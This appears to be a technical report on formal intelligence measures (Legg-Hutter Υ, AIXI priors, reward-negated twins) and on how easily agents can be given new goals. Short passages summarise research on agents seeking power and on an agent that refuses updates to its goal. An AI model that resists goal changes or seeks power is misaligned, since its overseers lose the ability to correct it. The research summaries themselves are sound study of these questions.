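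The comparison of weights below is another original derivation. To keep it simple, leave out the time intervals and let w(ρ, g) be the weight of a world and a goal together, which in Goertzel's definition is ν(ρ)γ(g, ρ). Folding turns each such pair into an environment without changing the expected reward. If W(μ) is the total weight of all the pairs that fold into the environment μ, then

Σ w(ρ, g) V(π, ρ, g) = Σ W(μ) V(π, μ)

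where the left side sums over pairs and the right side over environments. So for goals that fold, any separate weighting gives every agent exactly the score that some weighting of environments would give it. The same is true for agents that receive their goal as an input, as long as the folded environment includes the goal's description in the observations.

Separating goals from worlds makes different weights seem natural. Legg and Hutter weight each environment μ by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the complexity of the whole environment. Someone who starts with a world ρ and a goal g might instead weight each by its own complexity and multiply, giving 2^(−K(ρ)) × 2^(−K(g)). This treats the world and the goal as independent.

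One can always describe a folded environment by giving the shortest program for the world, then the shortest program for the goal, and then a fixed routine that combines them. (The reference machine can tell where one program ends and the next begins, because no valid program is the beginning of another.) If the routine takes c bits, then

K(folded) ≤ K(ρ) + K(g) + c

and therefore

2^(−K(folded)) ≥ 2^(−c) × 2^(−K(ρ)) × 2^(−K(g))

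The number c depends on the reference machine but not on the world or the goal, so folding never gives a pair much less weight than independent weights would. It can give a pair far more, because a joint description of the world and the goal needs to include their common parts only once.

Suppose an agent takes a quiz of 90 true-or-false questions, and someone has chosen the correct answers by tossing a coin. The agent gets a mark immediately after each answer, and the answer key goes up on a screen at the end. The world has to contain the key in order to display it, and the goal has to contain the key in order to award the marks. Say that each needs another 10 bits for everything else. Then K(ρ) and K(g) are both 100, but a joint description takes only 90 + 10 + 10 = 110 bits. Ignoring c, the two weights are

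independent: 2^(−100) × 2^(−100) = 2^(−200)

joint: 2^(−110)

The joint weight is larger by a factor of 2^90, or about 10^27. This factor grows without limit as the quiz gets longer, so no constant like c can account for it.

The difference disappears if the key is on the screen before the quiz starts. The goal "match the key on the screen" then awards the same marks in this world, and it takes about 10 bits because it doesn't need to contain the key. This world and this simpler goal have an independent weight of about 2^(−110), the same as the joint weight. So the difference is large only if the goal depends on information that is built into the world but hasn't yet appeared in the history.

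Whether the extra weight is a flaw depends on what one wants to measure. In practice, worlds and goals often share an origin. The person who writes an exam usually writes the answer key too, and people mostly want things that exist in the world they live in. But someone interested in retargetability wants to know how an agent copes with goals unrelated to how its world was built. Describing the quiz world together with marking by any other random key takes about 200 bits. There are about 2^90 such keys, so their total joint weight is about the same as that of the key on the screen. Under independent weights, every key would have the same weight.

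Goertzel's definition can reproduce the joint weights, because γ(g, ρ) is allowed to depend on the world. Let K(g | ρ) be the length of the shortest program that produces the goal when the shortest program for the world is already available. A standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the chain rule, states that up to a constant

K(ρ, g) = K(ρ) + K(g | ρ)

where K(ρ, g) is the complexity of the pair. In the quiz, K(g | ρ) is only 10 bits, because the key comes from the world. Choosing ν(ρ) = 2^(−K(ρ)) and γ(g, ρ) = 2^(−K(g | ρ)) therefore gives a weight of 2^(−110), as folding does.

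A pair can still be more complex than the environment it folds into, because the goal might include elaborate rules for scoring histories that never occur in its world, and folding discards them. But if the visible history determines the rewards in an environment μ, a program for μ contains a rule for the observations and a rule for the rewards. Using these as the world and the goal gives a pair at most a constant more complex than μ. With conditional weights, the simplest pair for each such environment therefore gets the same weight as the environment has in Υ, up to a constant factor.

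### Choosing the reference machine

These constants are harmless in many uses of Kolmogorov complexity, but they can completely change the ranking of agents. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows how to build a reference machine that favours any chosen environment. The machine runs the favoured environment when its program is the single digit 1, and every ordinary program must start with a long string of zeros. The favoured environment then has a weight of one half, and the weights of all the others add up to almost nothing.

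If the favoured environment is chess, Deep Blue scores close to 0.5, while the simple learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above it scores close to 0. Legg and Hutter had warned that the choice of machine could affect agents' relative scores. Hibbard argues that the measure can be unbiased only if the machine is restricted in some way.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved stronger results that apply to AIXI itself. They use a slightly wider class of environments and discount future rewards. Their main construction, which they call a dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and a trap environment built around it. The trap behaves exactly like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The dogmatic prior gives the trap a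 weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε can be arbitrarily small.

Suppose ε is 0.01. AIXI then starts out 99% confident that it is in the trap. Following π doesn't change this confidence, because the trap and the usual mixture predict the same observations and rewards until AIXI departs from π. If it departs, it expects at most about 0.0099, since it gets nothing in the trap and at most 1 otherwise. As long as AIXI expects π to earn more than 0.01, it will therefore keep following π and won't discover that the trap isn't real, because it could only discover that by departing from π.

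Several theorems follow:

- AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it uses a different machine from the one that defines Υ. One chooses a computable policy with a score near the minimum and gives AIXI the prior that makes it follow that policy.
- AIXI can also score badly if it keeps its own machine and the measure changes. One environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. If this environment has nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 and the best agents score close to 1.
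- Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable prior.

Doing nothing may still earn little reward under the last theorem. The maximum may itself be low, because the trap takes away the rewards that a better policy would have earned.

Prediction doesn't have this problem. When the universal prior is used to predict a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors, because the predictor sees the correct answer every time. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can prevent it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct the prior.

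One can describe the trap as a world combined with a goal that gives the usual rewards only until the agent first departs from π. In effect, the dogmatic prior puts enormous weight on the goal "behave like π". In Leike and Hutter's version, the observations also freeze when the agent departs from π, so the world changes too. But their proof requires only the loss of reward, and AIXI would behave the same way if the observations continued as normal. A bad choice of weights for goals is therefore enough to make AIXI dogmatic.

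Requiring that a dogmatic machine and an ordinary one can each simulate the other with a short extra program would not rule out every dogmatic machine. For ε = 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. In the other direction, the extra length is at most roughly the combined complexity of the ordinary machine, π and ε, which is modest if π is simple. Leike and Hutter also point out that this requirement just moves the arbitrary choice to the machine used for the comparison.

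### Stating the weights openly

Goertzel's weights are no less arbitrary. Goertzel and Monroe concede in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that this kind of approach "always depends on who is defining the complexity measure". They argue that the choice of measure stops mattering for very large objects, but does matter for the medium-sized problems that intelligence deals with in the real world.

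The best defense of separate weights is that people can see them. To build a dogmatic prior into γ, someone would have to write down that nearly all the weight goes to goals that forbid departing from π, and readers could object. With Υ, someone can hide the same decision in the reference machine's instruction set, where few people would notice it.

This is an advantage, but it depends on how people state the weights. If ν and γ both come from program lengths, a strange reference machine can distort them just as it distorts Υ. Checking γ alone isn't enough. A world could contain a device that destroys everything the agent values as soon as it departs from π. Giving that world a large ν would produce the same dogmatic behaviour even with ordinary goals.

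Two works from 2026 show both ways of handling the weights. Genewein and colleagues use Υ, which has a single weight for each combination of dynamics and reward function. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task as an environment paired with a utility function that scores a whole episode, and weights each task using a probability distribution over these pairs. This distribution can link particular goals to particular worlds, as Goertzel's γ can. For statements about autonomy, Majumdar adds a separate distribution over goals and a procedure that turns each goal into a complete task.

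Majumdar concludes that every definition of artificial general intelligence depends on the distribution of tasks, so a claim that a system is general has no clear meaning until someone specifies that distribution. The framework also sets fixed limits on computation, memory, data, time and the use of tools, instead of dividing by the resources used, as Goertzel does. This avoids rewarding an agent that performs badly for using few resources.

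Besides the average score, Majumdar defines the score that an agent reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 on 95% of tasks and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.855, but the level it reaches on 99% of tasks is 0. A measure like this would be useful for retargetability, where reliability matters as well as average success. However, Majumdar's treatment of robustness again groups changes of goal with changes of world. Rephrased instructions, noisy observations, modified rewards and altered dynamics all count as changes that turn one task into another.

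### Why equal weights do not work

Hibbard proved that, under certain conditions, all agents are equally intelligent if we give every goal the same weight to avoid arbitrary choices.

The proof replaces Legg and Hutter's environments with finite tables. For each state and action, a table gives the next state, an observation and a reward. All tables with the same number of states get the same weight, and no table returns to an earlier state during the test. Every agent then has the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, in which David Wolpert and William Macready showed that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems.

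In the simplest case, an agent chooses once between A and B, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. That makes four possible goals. A gives 1 under two of them, and so does B, so every agent averages 0.5. Learning doesn't help with a second choice, because A gives 1 the second time under exactly half of the goals where it gave 1 the first time.

Hibbard's general proof works the same way. It compares tables that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent first reaches that state in the same way in each table, so it can't tell from experience which reward to expect.

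The proof changes only the rewards, not the states or observations, so the result holds in each world separately. Even if an agent understands its world perfectly, it can't do better than chance on average when every assignment of rewards is equally likely. The result doesn't apply to an agent that receives the goal as an input, since it can look up which action gives the higher reward.

Hibbard argues that the physical universe satisfies the condition that states never repeat, because some irreversible process is always under way somewhere. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments whose past helps predict their future. He suggests writing environments as programs in an ordinary programming language, with numerical actions and observations, so that similar actions tend to have similar results.

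Hibbard was interested in finding a reference machine for which all agents have nearly the same score under Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ. The difficulty was that Υ counts each environment once, however many programs produce it. Leike and Hutter later constructed such a machine for a version of the measure that adds up programs instead, and for agents that care only about the first m cycles. Each program begins with m bits that determine which of the agent's first m actions the machine reverses. All reversal patterns are equally likely, so the agent's actions reach the environment as a random sequence whatever it does. The goals can be perfectly regular here because the world scrambles the actions, whereas Hibbard's result needs only random goals. Skill can therefore become irrelevant when all possibilities are weighted equally in either the goals or the worlds.

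### Goals that trivial agents achieve

Favouring simple goals is the obvious alternative if equal weights don't work, but it gives more weight to many goals that require no intelligence. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of AI alignment, calls this the degeneracy problem in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*. When a measure allows arbitrary utility functions, some of them make very simple agents optimal, even though these agents do nothing we would normally call intelligent, such as modelling the outside world.

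An agent that ignores its observations and always presses A perfectly achieves the goal "always press A" in every world. If this were the only goal, the agent would be exactly as intelligent as AIXI. Adding up many goals reduces the problem, because the same agent fails completely at "always press B", which is about equally simple. But a large γ for either goal would still reward an agent that has learned nothing about its world.

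A blog post, *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, suggests measuring an agent's intelligence by how well it achieves convergent instrumental goals. These are intermediate aims, such as acquiring energy, that help with almost any final goal. A machine that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make staples would both do well, and neither would lose points for failing to make what the other wants. In Goertzel's terms, this puts most of the weight on a few widely useful goals. But the post acknowledges that some final goals make an agent look unintelligent on this measure. An agent that wanted to die as quickly as possible would acquire very little energy, however cleverly it pursued that goal.

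In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Alex Appel instead define intelligence relative to a particular goal, a prior over how the world might be, and a baseline distribution over policies. Roughly, the score measures how unlikely a policy drawn at random from the baseline is to do at least as well as the agent. If one policy in a thousand would, the agent scores about 10 bits.

This largely solves the problem of trivial goals. If the baseline favours simple policies, and one in eight of the policies drawn from it always presses A, then no agent can score more than 3 bits for the goal "always press A". To get a high score, an agent needs a goal that few simple policies achieve.

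It also creates a new way to cheat. If the goal is to follow a long list of random actions exactly, almost no policy drawn from the baseline would achieve it, so a machine that just reads out the list gets a very high score. This is the goal "behave like π" again, but here it inflates one agent's score instead of distorting a weighted sum.

Kosoy has also explored subtracting the complexity of the goal and of the prior from the score. If the list takes 1,000 bits to describe, so does the goal of following it, and the machine's advantage disappears. An agent then scores well only if its goal is much simpler than the policies needed to achieve it. For practical purposes, complexity also has to include computing time. Otherwise, a short program that searches every possible chess game would count as a simple way to play perfectly, even though no real computer could finish running it.

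A score of this kind applies to one agent and one goal, so it doesn't require choosing γ. It still depends on a reference machine, but Kosoy argues that changing the machine shifts the score by at most a constant number of bits. With Υ, changing the machine can move AIXI from the highest score almost to the lowest.

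## Can two agents with the same score differ in how easily they take on a new goal?

Yes, two agents can differ in how much work it takes to give them a new goal, even if they behave identically in every situation. Υ adds up success over combinations of worlds and goals, so agents that succeed in quite different combinations can get the same score. The sum also doesn't include how much work it takes to change an agent's goal. The scores and bounds below are original calculations, not published results.

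The simplest kind of tie is between the two household robots compared earlier, one that can do every chore in a single house and one that can only vacuum. Each cell below gives the all-chores robot's result and then the vacuuming robot's, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| | Vacuum | Dishes | Laundry | Windows | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0.25 |
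| House 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.25 |
| House 3 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.25 |
| House 4 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.25 |
| Column average | 0.25 / 1 | 0.25 / 0 | 0.25 / 0 | 0.25 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

Both robots score 4/16. A row average is the share of chores a robot can do in one house, so it measures goal breadth. A column average is the share of houses in which it can do one chore, so it measures world breadth. The all-chores robot's highest row average is 1 and its highest column average is 0.25, while the vacuuming robot's are 0.25 and 1.

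Robots with different abilities can also have the same averages. A robot that can do only one chore in each house, and a different one each time, averages 0.25 in every row and column. So does a robot with a one-in-four chance of success at any chore in any house.

Two agents can also tie when the cells have unequal weights. Suppose one agent has a Υ of 0.3 and another has a Υ of 0.2. If the first tosses a fair coin at the start and switches to a policy that scores 0.1 on tails, its Υ also becomes 0.2, because expected reward is averaged over the two outcomes.

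### Three ways to change a goal

A full row shows that a robot can do every chore in a house, but not how its owner gets it to switch from vacuuming to dishes. The owner might only have to name the new chore, or might have to reward the robot for a week or call an engineer.

A definition of retargetability therefore has to include a limit on effort. An agent is retargetable over a set of goals in a given world if, for each goal, someone can get it to do nearly as well as the best possible agent for that goal without exceeding a fixed amount of effort. Without the limit, every program would be retargetable, since an engineer could always delete it and install another. A modest limit also means the agent has to keep its skill and knowledge, because relearning the whole house from nothing would take too much effort.

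There are three ways to make the change, and each has its own kind of cost:

- Change the rewards. The agent has to discover the new goal, and the cost is the time and reward it loses while doing so.
- State the new goal. The cost is producing a description that the agent can use.
- Edit the agent. The cost is finding and changing the parts that determine what it pursues.

An agent's rule already covers histories in which the rewards change or an instruction arrives, so changing the rewards or stating a goal does not change the agent. Editing the rule creates a different agent with its own Υ.

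Two machines can behave identically and still differ in how easily they take on a new goal. For example, two machines might both walk to the top-right corner of an open floor of 100 squares. One looks up its next move in a table with an entry for each square. The other stores the coordinates of its destination and works out a route. If they always make the same moves, they are the same agent in Legg and Hutter's sense, and they get the same score however the environments are weighted. But to send them to the bottom-left corner by the shortest route, an engineer would have to change two numbers in the route-finder and all 100 entries in the table.

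Legg and Hutter knowingly accept that their measure ignores how an agent works internally. They discuss the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up its answers, and reply that they don't care whether an agent runs a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it performs well. That is reasonable for measuring performance, but it means that no measure of this type can detect how easy an agent is to edit.

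*The ground of optimization* gives a physical definition of retargetability that distinguishes the two machines. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change to it would make it tend towards a different end state. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a new place, but no such change will make a ball roll anywhere other than to the bottom of its valley. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells. The essay treats robustness, the ability to reach the same end state despite disturbances, as a separate property. This distinction is close to the one between goal breadth and world breadth.

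Other work measures how hard it is to take on a new goal by how much the agent's behaviour has to change. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) defines telic-controllability, which holds when an agent can reach any of the outcomes its goal distinguishes by changing its default policy in a finite number of limited steps. The size of a step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This measure suits an agent that adjusts gradually to new goals, but it would not separate the table from the route-finder, since their behaviour changes by the same amount.

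*General agents contain world models* (2025) provides a way to express the reliability of agents that receive a description of the goal. Its definition uses a failure rate, which limits how far the agent's chance of success may fall below that of an optimal agent, and a maximum depth, which limits how complicated the goals may be. The agent has to meet the standard for every goal within that depth. This is much stricter than requiring a high average, which an agent can achieve while failing completely at a few goals.

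The way a goal is described also affects how easily an agent takes it on. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) studies planners that use a learned model to predict how close each action will bring them to the goal, and choose actions on that basis. Such a planner can get stuck even if its predictions are perfect. With the same model, it reaches goals it otherwise misses when it aims at a nearer target taken from recorded experience. An agent may therefore seem hard to retarget only because people give it goals in an unhelpful form.

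An agent might also resist a change of goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) models this by including the agent's current goal in the state of the world, where actions can affect it, and by letting the agent accept or refuse an update. An agent that could pursue any goal but refused every update would have great goal breadth, but in practice it could not be retargeted.

### Retargeting a training process or a search

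Two proposals from 2022 use the word "retargetable" to mean different things. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) applies it to any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses among outcomes. If the outcomes are divided into two sets, A and B, the procedure is retargetable from A to B when some fixed rearrangement of the parameter makes it favour B in every case where it previously favoured A.

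Turner and Tadepalli give the example of the video game Pac-Man, with three possible outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man, or he survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a utility-maximiser chooses death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Pac-Man survives in both cases, so for every utility function that favours death there are two rearranged ones that favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this count and use it to argue that retargetable procedures tend to keep their options open. They regard this as a form of seeking power.

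Their definition covers some procedures that nobody could direct. A procedure that ignores its parameter and picks an outcome at random counts as retargetable from death to survival, because it survives two times out of three and so never favors death in the first place. A procedure that always picks death does not count, but a person who wants Pac-Man to eat the cherry has no influence over either procedure.

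When the procedure trains an agent, Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process rather than to the trained agent. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure from a series of dangerous rooms. DQN, a learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so it won't train an agent that leaves, whatever rewards are assigned to the game's items. Suppose an algorithm that explores better trains an agent that stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword found elsewhere. If the two rewards are swapped, the algorithm will instead train an agent that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for exploration, to be more retargetable still.

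This setup retrains a network from the same starting point for each new set of rewards. A trained agent's skill doesn't have to carry over to new rewards, so a highly retargetable training process could produce agents that are each useless for any goal but their own.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, starts instead with an agent that has already been trained. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), he describes general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a wide range and returns a plan for achieving it. Anyone who can change that input can retarget the search, just as someone using a route-finding program can enter a different destination.

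*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* turns this into a plan for controlling AI systems. Researchers would find the system's internal search process and its internal concept for what they want it to pursue, then directly set that concept as the search's goal. The plan assumes that trained systems contain such a search and form concepts corresponding to the ones people care about. According to the post, either assumption could fail, and choosing the right target would remain a problem.

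Whether an agent would still be competent after its goal changed depends on its heuristics, the shortcuts that make a search fast enough to be useful. Wentworth argues that heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. A busy person planning a shopping trip or a holiday does well to look for a free slot in the calendar first. The straight-line distance to a destination is a useful guide for most road trips. An agent can also create heuristics by general methods, such as solving an easier version of the problem that ignores most of the constraints.

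One commenter on the proposal objects that the best search programs rely on shortcuts made for a single goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, combines search with specialised ways of judging which positions are likely to win. The commenter imagines giving it a goal about pawns instead. If that goal were to finish with as many pawns as possible, the search would still work, but much of Stockfish's stored knowledge about winning would be useless.

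Both arguments seem right about their own examples. A new destination doesn't change the map, so most of a route-finder's knowledge is still useful. Stockfish's most valuable knowledge is about which positions lead to a win, and very little of it is just about how the pieces move. So how much an agent loses when its goal changes depends on how much of its knowledge is about the world and how much is about the old goal.

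Some experimental evidence suggests that researchers can redirect a trained agent by editing it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. They found that eleven channels at one stage of the network tracked the cheese's position. Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage often made the agent go to a location they had chosen.

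The edits only partly controlled where the agent went. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the agent's typical probability per step of following the direct path there. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At a constant 0.695 per step, an agent would follow a ten-step direct path to the end only about 2.6% of the time, although it could still arrive by a less direct route. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits.

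It is also unclear whether these edits changed the agent's goal. The network behaved as if the cheese were somewhere else, so one could equally say that its goal was still to reach the cheese and the edits changed only its record of where the cheese was. The same ambiguity arose with the two buttons, but here it is inside an agent.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) edited a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. By changing its internal representation of future moves, they got it to take a longer route than it normally would in 56% to 99% of cases, depending on the level type and the layer edited. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the puzzle, so the successful edits changed its plan but not its goal.

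### The price of finding out the goal

In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how much reward an agent loses by having to discover a new goal from its rewards. The case has two equally weighted environments, each with buttons A and B. In one environment, pressing A in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k), and in the other, pressing B does.

| Agent | A pays | B pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
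| Presses A, then switches to B if A did not pay | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Receives the goal in advance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An agent that isn't told the goal can average at most 0.75. The first press is worth half the total reward, and the agent has seen nothing that indicates which button to choose, so that press earns 0.25 on average. The later presses together can earn at most 0.5.

The second and third agents are equally good at pressing buttons, so the remaining 0.25 comes from having to find out the goal. Legg and Hutter warned that rewards confound solving a task with learning what the task is, and here the 0.25 measures the score lost to that learning. In Goertzel's framework, agents that can understand the goal they receive as an input avoid this loss.

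Not knowing the goal loses an agent more reward as the number of possible goals grows. If only one of ten buttons gives a reward, an agent that doesn't know which one can do no better than try them one by one, which earns about 0.20 on average. An agent that knows the right button still earns 1.0.

The score an agent loses by needing a trial run also depends on how the reward is spread over time. If the first press in the two-button case carried only 1% of the total reward, the loss would fall to 0.005, and an agent that needs a trial run would score almost the same as one that understands its instructions. But the difference between the agents would matter just as much to someone who needs the right button pressed the first time.

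### Instructions as observations

A defender of Υ could reply that the measure already covers agents that receive instructions, because an instruction is just another observation. The environment can show the agent a star before the first press and then reward only presses of A. An agent that takes the star to mean "press A" earns 1.0 in this environment.

However, the sum also includes an environment that shows a star and rewards only B. Its program is about equally short, because it differs only in which button it rewards. Suppose an agent first takes the star to mean "press A" and switches to B if it gets no reward. It scores 1.0 where A is rewarded and 0.5 where B is, for an average of 0.75. An agent that learns from rewards and never looks at the star gets the same average, so starting with a meaning for the star doesn't raise the average.

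The two programs might differ by a few bits. If the program for "star means A, circle means B" is three bits shorter than the program for the reverse, it gets eight times the weight, and an agent that starts with this interpretation averages about 0.94. But this advantage comes from a quirk of the reference machine, and a different machine could make the program for the reverse shorter.

A suitable choice of weights removes even this advantage. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a symmetric universal prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. If every cycle has a fixed maximum reward and these maximums add up to 1, one way to get this symmetry is to pair each environment with an equally weighted partner whose reward in each cycle is the maximum minus the original's reward. An agent that follows signs but never looks at its rewards behaves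 the same way in both environments, so its rewards across the pair total 1 and its average is also exactly 1/2, whatever meaning it gives the signs.

The reply is stronger when the environment keeps giving instructions. Suppose a star or a circle appears at random before every press, and each sign always means the same button. An agent that ignores the signs earns 0.5 on average, while one that works out what they mean from its first press earns 0.75. Learning to follow instructions within an environment therefore raises an agent's Υ.

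Already understanding instructions adds little to an agent's score, though it is a large part of what makes people easy to direct. A new employee who understands "file these by date" doesn't have to learn what it means by trial and error. There are computable environments in which English words have their usual meanings, and an agent that knew English would do well in many of them. But specifying a language takes a long program, so these environments have tiny weights.

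### What a near-perfect score guarantees

Two agents with the same score can differ less when that score is near the maximum. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high Υ must perform well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. In the grid of houses and chores, a robot that scores 15/16 has failed only once, so it can do at least three of the four chores in every house and each chore in at least three of the four houses.

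To see how far this defence extends to Υ, fix some way of dividing each environment into a world ρ and a goal g, and let w(ρ, g) be its weight. Let V*(ρ, g) be the most that any agent could earn there, even one that knew the world and the goal from the start. The total weighted shortfall of an agent π is

ε = Σ w(ρ, g) [V*(ρ, g) − V(π, ρ, g)]

No term in this sum is negative, so the terms for any one world add up to at most ε. Let w be the combined weight of all the goals in that world. Dividing by w gives

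average shortfall in the world ≤ ε/w

Grouping the terms by goal gives the same bound for one goal across many worlds. In the grid, each house has a weight of 1/4, so when ε = 1/16, the average shortfall in a house is at most 1/4, or one chore in four.

The weights in Υ are usually far smaller than that. For ε = 0.01 and a world with a weight of w = 2^(−20), the bound is

0.01 × 2^20 ≈ 10,486

This guarantees nothing, since a shortfall can never be more than 1. The agent could fail at every goal in that world and still have a total shortfall of 0.01. ε would have to be below about one ten-millionth to guarantee an average shortfall of at most 0.1 in that world.

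Even AIXI may not have a total shortfall that small, because it also has to find out its goals. Suppose each of the two-button environments has a weight of 2^(−10). An agent would earn 2 across the two if it knew the goal in each, but no agent that has to find out the goal can earn more than 1.5. Every agent therefore has a shortfall of at least 0.5 × 2^(−10) = 2^(−11), or about 0.0005, so the bound can't guarantee anything for any agent about a world with a weight below 2^(−11).

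One could instead measure how close an agent comes to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter proved that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to it. But a score near AIXI's does not guarantee good performance in any particular environment, because an agent can offset failures in some environments by doing better than AIXI in others.

The bound also covers only the agent's performance. A table and a route-finder that behave identically have the same ε, so even a tiny shortfall would not show that an engineer could easily edit the agent.

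*Intelligence via ultrafilters* expresses doubt that anyone will prove interesting structural properties of Legg and Hutter's measure, since a result that didn't depend on their specific choices would surely be weak. The shortfall bound is a result of this kind, because it holds for any set of weights.

Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about the measure itself, and suggest that scores should in principle improve with more computing power and data. But each halving of ε extends the guarantee only to worlds one bit more complex, and specifying even an ordinary house and its contents would take far more than 20 bits.

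## Does the measure penalise an agent that ignores the goal it is given?

The measure does penalise an agent that ignores its given goal, but the size of the penalty depends on the reference machine, and a skilled agent with a fixed goal may score no higher than an inert object. In Legg and Hutter's version, where rewards are never negative, an agent that ignores its rewards still collects some of them. If rewards can be negative and the reference machine treats gains and losses evenly, such an agent scores exactly 0. The examples below with buttons, chess and vacuuming are this report's own calculations, not published results.

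### Reward for doing nothing

Legg and Hutter expected an agent that acts at random to score lower than any other agent that isn't trying to do badly. They could not conclude that its expected reward, V, is low in every environment, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) point out in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* that environments with a constant observation and reward are highly probable on many reference machines. Each such environment adds the same amount to every agent's score.

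This free reward does not affect the ranking of agents, but lucky reward does. In the earlier example with two buttons, an agent that always pressed A earned 0.25 less on average than one that switched to the other button when A did not pay. If the program in which A pays is three bits shorter than the other program, the agent that always presses A averages 0.89 and the one that switches averages 0.94, so the penalty for ignoring the reward shrinks to about 0.06.

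Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also objected on practical grounds to rewards that are never negative. A longer test raises every agent's total, so a rising score may mean that the agent is learning or just that the test ran longer. They proposed rewards between −1 and 1, and balanced environments, in which an agent that acts at random has an expected total of 0.

An agent with a fixed habit can still average above or below 0 in a balanced environment. In one example, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, and each cell has a button. Pressing the white ball's button gives a reward of 1, pressing the black ball's button gives −1, and pressing the third gives 0. The white ball is in the first cell half the time, and the black ball is never there. A robot that acts at random averages 0, so the environment is balanced. But a robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2,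 which is better than chance, without looking at the balls or the rewards. A robot that always presses the second button, or always the third, averages −1/4.

### Reward-negated twins

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, remove this kind of luck by pairing each environment with a twin whose rewards have the opposite sign. They take rewards from a finite set of rational numbers between −1 and 1 that contains −r whenever it contains r. When rewards can be negative, their total may not exist. For example, if rewards alternate between +1 and −1 forever, the running total never converges. Alexander and Hutter therefore admit only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1.

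The twin of an environment μ is

μ′(o, r | h) = μ(o, −r | h′)

where h is the history so far and h′ is the same history with every reward negated. Negating the past rewards matters when an environment reacts to its own payments. If a light turns green after the agent's first gain in μ, it turns green after the agent's first loss in μ′.

When the visible history determines the rewards, μ combines some world ρ with a goal g, and its twin μ′ combines the same ρ with the goal −g, so only the goal changes. Alexander and Hutter contrast negation with subtracting 1 from every reward. An agent that knew its environment perfectly would behave the same after the subtraction, unless it could end the interaction. For example, a player has no reason to leave a slot machine that pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately leave one that pays between −1 and 0. Negation generally changes what the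 agent should do.

The reference machine also has to give μ and μ′ the same complexity. Alexander and Hutter show how to convert any machine into a symmetric one by adding a bit to the start of every program. If the bit is 0, the new machine runs the rest of the program as before. If the bit is 1, it negates the rewards in the history, runs the rest of the program on the modified history, and negates the resulting reward. Every program for μ then has a counterpart of equal length for μ′. The construction must encode histories so that no code is the ending of another, so that the machine can find where the program stops and the history starts.

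Suppose an agent presses a button twice, choosing A or B each time. In one environment, each press of A gives a reward of 1/2 and each press of B gives a reward of -1/2. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped.

| Agent | A earns, B costs | A costs, B earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Presses A, then switches if A cost it reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Presses A, then switches if A earned it reward | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
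| Knows which button earns | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third agent is what Alexander and Hutter call the dual of the second, because it does what the second would do if every reward had the opposite sign. Writing π′ for the dual of π, they prove that

V(π, μ′) = −V(π′, μ)

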